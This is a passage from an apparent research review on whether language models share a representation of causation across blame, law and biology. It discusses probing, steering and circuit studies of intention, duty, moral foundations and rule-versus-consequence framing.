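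Direction also leaves out most of what people disagree about in the river case. Solvent kills fish whether the lethal amount is 120, 80 or 50 kilograms, so a perfect direction probe could give the same reading for both plants at all three thresholds. It would not show whether the deaths depended on plant B or whether the model considered plant B a cause. Answering those questions would require separate probes for dependence and for the model's verdict, trained on cases in which the direction stays the same.

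### Partial sharing

Research by Sakata and colleagues on membership in larger categories suggests how causal representations might be partly shared. They found that directions from one domain could often be used to read category membership in another, but steered the model poorly there. They also tried replacing their separate mappings with a single one for all five domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the single mapping identified the correct category 66% of the time, compared with 75% for the separate ones, and steered the model successfully 36% of the time, compared with 56%.

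The domains still had similar layouts. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes formed by each domain's category points, using a measure that does not require matching a place to a person or an organism. The average distance between two of the five domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and unrelated material. Causes and effects could likewise be arranged similarly for blame and biology, but in separate parts of the hidden state. The model would then have learned the same pattern twice, which is not enough for the single-concept view.

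Their method also offers a stricter test of whether a model uses a representation. They changed only an item's immediate category and checked whether its wider categories changed to match. When they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. A causal version of the test would change the model's representation of the lethal threshold from 120 to 50 kilograms. If the model uses that representation, this one change should stop it from answering that the fish would have lived without plant A, or that they would have lived without plant B.

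*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) found a different kind of partial sharing in how models respond to irrelevant details. In one problem, the model has to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second. The prompt also mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost two-thirds lower with the larger floor.

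The researchers trained probes to predict which problems would produce such drops. Some problems contained an irrelevant quantity, like the floor area, and others contained a distractor in the same units as the answer. The probe directions for these two kinds of detail had a cosine similarity of 0.018. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*)/(|*u*||*v*|).

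Each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity about 0.017 above or below zero, so the two probes were about as unrelated as two random directions.

The same parts of the model nevertheless mattered for both kinds of detail. The researchers switched off four attention heads, components that move information between tokens. On 20 problems with distractors in the same units, this removed the drop in confidence and usually turned it into a rise. It also worked on problems with other irrelevant quantities, but mostly not on problems that restated a quantity in different units. Nearly all the effect came from one head, and accuracy on other problems did not fall. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek models.

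Mishra and colleagues suggest that shared heads pass on the influence of the distracting detail, and that a separate direction then encodes it for each kind of problem. This may be right for Qwen, but the low similarity is weaker evidence of separate directions than it looks. They had only 35 problems of the first kind, and many different directions can separate 35 points in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Two probes trained on different halves of the same material might also have low similarity. A comparison of blame with biology would need that baseline before nearly perpendicular probes could count as evidence of separate concepts.

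### When two circuits count as one mechanism

Researchers can also compare domains by finding the circuit for each, meaning the small set of components and connections that a model relies on for a task. Recent studies show that neither overlap between circuits nor a lack of it is enough to show whether blame and biology use the same mechanism.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits for a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, the prompt repeats A B C and the model has to predict D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. In five Pythia models, this produced circuits with different connections, as if the models had specialised mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

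The differences between the circuits did not matter. Connections found only for one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states from one group also worked when the researchers inserted them into the processing of another. Even repeated searches with the same group of tokens found different circuits. Much of the apparent specialisation came from the search method, which has to choose among interchangeable connections. A search could find different circuits for blame and liability for the same reason, especially since legal questions use rarer words.

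Overlap between tasks' circuits can mislead just as easily. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. For circuits built from large components with one common search method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Even the addition and science circuits overlapped heavily.

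In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were blocks that process each token separately, and one was an attention head that mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. These components seem to be needed for almost any task. If questions about blame and biology both depended on them, that would not be evidence that the model applies one concept of cause to both.

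The answer also depends on the level of detail. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's. But the circuits varied greatly between examples, and the neurons common to at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Someone comparing blame with biology could therefore find one mechanism among a model's large components and two among its neurons.

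Comparing what circuits do is a better test of a shared mechanism than comparing which parts they contain. There is a good case that a model uses one mechanism for blame and biology if the components it uses to judge dependence in questions about blame are enough for it to judge dependence in biology, and if states from one domain work correctly in the other. Removing those components should also harm the model's answers to causal questions more than its answers to questions about arithmetic or geography. Otherwise, the shared mechanism may not be specific to causation.

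These tests must also detect separate mechanisms where they exist. Makou and colleagues checked this by training small models to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Direct interventions confirmed that six of the models used different components for copying and recall, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms in those six. For causation, researchers could train a small model to judge dependence from the story when the question is about biology, but to name whoever broke a rule when the question is about blame. If a method found only one mechanism in that model, researchers could not trust it when it found only one in other models.

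## Intention, duty and blame in models' hidden states

People assign blame for a harm by considering what someone caused, what they knew, whether they acted freely and what they owed the victim. A model might combine the last three with a causal judgment that it also uses in law and science, or it might assign blame from those three alone. Several 2026 studies looked for moral information in models' hidden states and altered it to try to change the models' judgments. They found that even small models carry usable information about intention and duty. None tested whether blame also draws on a representation of causation.

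### Who is to blame for the artillery strike?

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one of its stories, a general orders an artillery strike on an abandoned building during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between buildings A and B. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on A anyway, and so does the soldier under his command. The strike injures the workers. In separate questions, the model rates each of the three people's responsibility and blame as "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

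Yu and colleagues labelled the stories by five dimensions, which they took from psychological theories of how people assign responsibility.

| Dimension | What it means | Example from the artillery story |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person acted deliberately, whether or not they wanted the outcome | The platoon leader chose building A on purpose |
| Voluntariness | The person acted freely, without orders or pressure | The soldier was under orders, so his action was not fully voluntary |
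| Foreknowledge | The person knew or should have foreseen what would happen | The platoon leader and the soldier knew about the workers |
| Controllability | The person had the practical means to prevent the outcome | The platoon leader could have chosen building B |
| Obligation | The person had a duty to prevent the outcome | A commander has a duty to avoid injuring bystanders |

Yu and colleagues wrote some of the stories themselves and adapted others from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Two psychologists independently answered every question in English and Chinese, and agreed on 86.8% of them. The benchmark includes only the questions on which the psychologists agreed.

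Of the 32 models tested, Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts most often, on 58.00% of questions. The average model scored 39.82% on blame and 43.10% on responsibility, where always giving the most common answer would score about 41%. The models were somewhat better at ranking the people in a story. The average correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.348 for responsibility and 0.400 for blame.

The researchers also wrote a fixed rule that turned the correct values of the five dimensions into an answer. It scored 46.91% on blame, better than the average model, but only 33.52% on responsibility. The rule had no separate input for how much each person contributed to the harm, although the psychologists were instructed to consider this. That omission may explain some of its errors, but a better rule might do well without that input.

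### Reading the five dimensions

Yu and colleagues then examined five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to reason step by step and recorded its hidden state *h* just before it answered. They trained a linear probe for each dimension to detect whether that dimension was present.

A probe could score well by memorising plots. To guard against this, the researchers sorted their own stories into eight types, including drownings, food allergies and military strikes. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, so a probe tested on the artillery story had not been trained on any military strikes. They averaged the accuracy on cases with the dimension and the accuracy on cases without it, so guessing would score 50%.

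Probes for intention and obligation came close to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Probes did worse on foreknowledge, especially in the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance in all five models. In most layers of the three larger models, the real probes also beat a classifier that used only short sequences of letters from the story.

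The researchers read these hidden states after the models had written out their reasoning, so a probe might have picked up a sentence such as "the general had a duty to check". But probes were slightly more accurate at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, averaging 73.8% compared with 71.1% just before the answer.

The obligation probe may have learned to detect who is in charge rather than who has a duty. In the researchers' own stories, each character's role determines whether they have a duty, so a parent or supervisor always has one. A probe that detected authority would therefore still work on a new type of story. The Reddit stories reduce this problem because the psychologists judged obligation in each one separately. Stories about the same supervisor on and off duty would test this explanation more directly.

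### Pushing judgments up and down

To test whether these directions affect judgments, Yu and colleagues steered the models along them. Because the dimensions often occur together, they first removed from each probe's weights *w* the part that they could reconstruct from the other probes' weights. If the columns of *W* are those other weights, the remaining direction is

*u* = *w* − *W*(*W*ᵀ*W* + γ*I*)⁻¹*W*ᵀ*w*,

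where *I* is the identity matrix and γ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. They scaled *u* to length 1 to get *v*, and changed the hidden state just before the answer to

*h*′ = *h* ± 8*v*.

The theories predict that more intention, foreknowledge or duty should raise responsibility and blame for a bad outcome. Steering succeeded on a question only if adding the direction raised the answer and subtracting it lowered the answer. When the original answer was already "high" or "no", the researchers tested only the change that was still possible. The steered answer also had to beat the answers from equally strong steering along a random direction and along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. A combination of model, dimension and judgment passed if steering succeeded on significantly more than half of its questions in each comparison.

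Of the 50 combinations of dimension, model and judgment, 33 passed at 60% of the way through the layers, compared with only 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed in all five models for both judgments at 60% and 80% depth. The other three dimensions passed in 13 of their 30 combinations at 60% depth. Foreknowledge affected both judgments in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. Controllability passed least often.

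This test is demanding, so a failure does not show that a model ignores a dimension. However, the significance test treated questions about the same story as independent, which probably made some results look more certain than they were.

Passing these tests also doesn't show that a model normally relies on the dimension, because steering can move its answers along a direction that plays little part in how it usually judges. When Llama-3.2-1B reasoned step by step, its blame rankings were almost uncorrelated with the experts' (0.011), but it still passed the tests for intention and obligation.

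### Shared inputs or a shared answer scale?

The same dimensions were easy to read in the responsibility and blame tasks, and intention and obligation shifted both judgments at the same depths. This suggests that the two judgments share some inputs, as we would expect under either the single-concept or the shared-core view.

The similar probe scores are weak evidence for this because the two tasks used the same stories and differed only in the final question. The steering results are better evidence, but both tasks used the same four answers, so a direction that simply made "high" more likely would raise both responsibility and blame. Removing what the five probes had in common may have weakened such a signal without eliminating it. A reversed question, such as how far the general should be excused, would help rule this out.

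Even if the overlap were confirmed, it would answer only part of the question. Responsibility and blame are both judgments about people, and the benchmark has no questions about liability or scientific explanation. A company can be liable without intending anything, and scientific explanations can involve things that have no intentions, such as rivers. Responsibility and blame could therefore share a signal for intention that isn't part of a general concept of cause.

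### The missing causal dimension

Yu and colleagues treated causation as part of the background of each story and did not probe for it, although the theories they used give it a central place. In the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory, for example, people first judge whether someone caused the harm. If the person acted intentionally, people ask about the person's reasons. If not, they ask whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so.

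The omission matters in the artillery story because the general, the platoon leader and the soldier all contributed to the same injuries and differ mainly in what they knew and how freely they acted. A model could rank them by blame without representing whether the injuries depended on each person's actions. The study therefore cannot show that the model uses a causal representation to assign blame, let alone one it also uses for biology. Ding and Zhang probed different models for causal direction and asked no questions about blame, so their results do not show this either.

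Controllability comes closest to causal dependence. If plant B's manager can help the fish only by stopping the discharge, the manager can prevent the deaths exactly when the discharge passes the but-for test. Yet controllability had the least consistent effect on models' judgments. In the earlier experiments on lifting a box, models likewise gave little weight to whether a contestant could have turned a failure into a success.

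The link is only suggestive. Controllability in the benchmark also covers skills and opportunities, such as whether someone can swim, and in most of the researchers' own stories each character's role determined controllability. A direct test would change the causal structure while keeping everyone's knowledge, freedom and duties the same. For example, a second battery could hit building A at the same moment, so that the workers would have been injured even without the general's order. Of the probes for the five dimensions, only the one for dependence should respond to this change.

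The size of the probed models also limits the findings. Across the 23 open models in the benchmark, larger ones agreed with the experts more often, and none of the five probed models reached an average of 50% on either judgment. More capable models might organise the same information differently or give controllability more weight. The researchers had no access to the hidden states of the commercial models in the benchmark, and even those were mostly smaller or faster versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

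### Separate directions for separate values

Moral judgment may depend on several representations. According to moral foundations theory, people judge conduct by at least five kinds of concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of them trained to follow instructions.

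The researchers collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and a similar number about mere breaches of convention. They averaged the models' hidden states over the scenarios for a foundation and subtracted the average over a contrasting set:

*v* = mean(*h* for the foundation) − mean(*h* for the contrast).

When tested on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, these directions separated posts about each foundation from the comparison material in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation. The separation was sometimes small, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group, measured at the best layer.

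Steering hidden states along the directions changed the models' answers to a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations, the score for the target moral foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Hidden states can also be broken down into many narrower features, including a group related to physical suffering and another related to emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, steering along the ten features closest to a foundation's direction had a stronger effect than steering along the direction itself.

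Yu, Yi and colleagues take this as support for the view that morality has several dimensions and does not reduce to harm. Their results are good evidence that the models distinguish these kinds of moral content. But a story about cruelty differs from one about disobedience in subject matter as well as in the value at stake, so some of the separation may reflect topic. The main steering criterion was also based only on the target foundation's score, so a direction that strengthened every moral concern could meet it.

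None of this is evidence against a shared concept of cause, because separate values could all use the same causal judgment. In the river case, the dead fish are mainly a matter of care, and the missing permit is a matter of authority. The scenarios did not vary whether an act made a difference to a harm, so they cannot show how the care direction relates to causation.

The directions could still help to explain the norm effect. Researchers could shift a model's hidden states along the authority direction, then ask it whether plant B caused the deaths and whether the fish would have lived without the plant's discharge. If only the first answer changed, the model would be adjusting its causal verdict for the broken rule while keeping its account of the causal facts fixed, as the shared-core view predicts. If both changed, the broken rule would be distorting that account too.

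### Rules and consequences

People can also judge an act by whether it follows a rule or by what it brings about, and this division within morality seems closer to causation. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested whether models represent these two ways of posing a moral question separately from the verdict.

Shi took scenarios from existing collections and added one of two types of question to each. A typical version of the first began "Given the social rule that", stated a rule and asked whether the act was acceptable. The second asked the model to consider "the outcomes and effects on those involved". For each type, the correct answer was "acceptable" in half the scenarios and "unacceptable" in the other half. Question type and correct verdict were therefore uncorrelated, so Shi could train a separate probe for each.

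In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe's readings correlated at 0.899 with the type of question and 0.025 with the verdict. The second probe's readings correlated at 0.856 with the verdict and 0.022 with the type of question. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave similar results. These models represent the two kinds of information separately.

It is less clear whether the first direction represents a style of reasoning. The probe scored 100% on new scenarios with the same kinds of question, but so did a classifier that only counted words. On 32 questions with new wording, the probe got 19 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. A keyword detector got 24 right. When Shi gave a model neutral questions, the direction did not predict which style of reasoning the model would use. Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed.

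Steering along the direction changed the balance between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" more than twice as much as steering along two random directions did. However, the reported results conflict for rule-based questions about acceptable acts. In one set of results, steering at strength 60 made "acceptable" more likely (+2.03), while in another, what appears to be the same steering at the same layer made it less likely (−1.08). Removing the direction had little selective effect, so the models' judgments do not depend on it alone.

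Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) ran into the same problem with wording in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on scenarios about duties, welfare, virtue, justice and common sense in six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on duties scored 0.67 on virtue, while one trained on common sense scored 0.51 on justice, where 0.5 is chance. The probes' predictions often changed when the researchers reworded the scenarios, so this uneven transfer may not mean that the models have partly separate moral representations. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B without making its ethical judgments more accurate.

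### Two names for one effect

A steering vector can have a plausible name but work through something more general than the name suggests. Xu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector from instructions to reason like a Kantian, who judges acts by the rules they follow, and another from instructions to reason like a utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce. Another model then scored every answer for both kinds of reasoning.

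In three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, a written instruction raised the score for the requested framework and lowered the score for its rival. The vectors moved both scores in the same direction by nearly the same amount, and the two sometimes produced identical answers. The researchers explained this by splitting the vectors into a shared part *s* and a distinctive part *d*:

Kantian vector = *s* + *d*, utilitarian vector = *s* − *d*.

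The distinctive part made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part was close to the direction produced by an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one. The method can separate some concepts, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone moved answers in opposite directions.

Xu and Sun point out that Shi did not use a competing framing as a control. But their main result does not apply directly to Shi's work, because Shi contrasted the two types of question with each other rather than with a neutral instruction. When Xu and Sun steered at normal strength along the difference between their two frameworks, they recovered about a tenth of the effect of a written instruction. With stronger steering, they recovered between a quarter and four tenths.

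The same control would help with intention and obligation. Researchers could push a model along each direction and ask it whether the platoon leader acted on purpose and whether he had a duty to protect the workers. If both pushes made "yes" more likely by the same amount for both questions, the directions would probably represent something like general blameworthiness.

### Does judging by consequences require causation?

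Someone who judges an act by its consequences has to predict what it would bring about. A simple version of the calculation is

value of act *a* = Σ P(*o* if someone does *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *o* is a possible outcome, *U*(*o*) is how good or bad it is, and the sum covers all the outcomes. The probabilities have to reflect what the act would cause. If fish die more often on nights when a warning light is on, switching the light off won't save them.

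Models are less reliable at comparing harms than at following simple prohibitions. In *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning about harm, most models scored between 0.72 and 0.93 when told to follow norms such as minimising the proportion of people harmed. Most scored between 0.87 and 0.99 with another set of norms that relied less on such comparisons. *CORDA* attributes the lower scores to models inconsistently comparing the harms that different acts would cause.

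Shi's questions mostly avoid this difficulty. In one, a doctor has two patients, a child and a 70-year-old, but only one dose of a drug. The consequence-based question states that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, so the model does not have to infer the effects of either choice. The other consequence-based questions mention outcomes in general terms, and Shi did not change a scenario's causal facts to see whether the model's answer changed too. The study of moral foundations did not test this either.

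Comparing rule-based with consequence-based reasoning is also a poor way to compare non-causal with causal reasoning. A rule against killing applies only to acts that cause death, so applying it can take as much causal judgment as weighing outcomes. Researchers would have to vary the causal facts in both types of question. In the doctor's case, they could add a second dose that arrives in time to save whichever patient doesn't get the first. A model that weighs consequences should then rate treating the child and treating the 70-year-old about equally, and researchers could use probes to test which hidden states reflect the change.

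Even if a model uses a causal representation to make such predictions, it may use a different one to assign blame. In the disjunctive river case, if plant A is certain to discharge, a manager who considers only the fish's survival has no reason to stop plant B. But after the fish die, many people would still count plant B among the causes.
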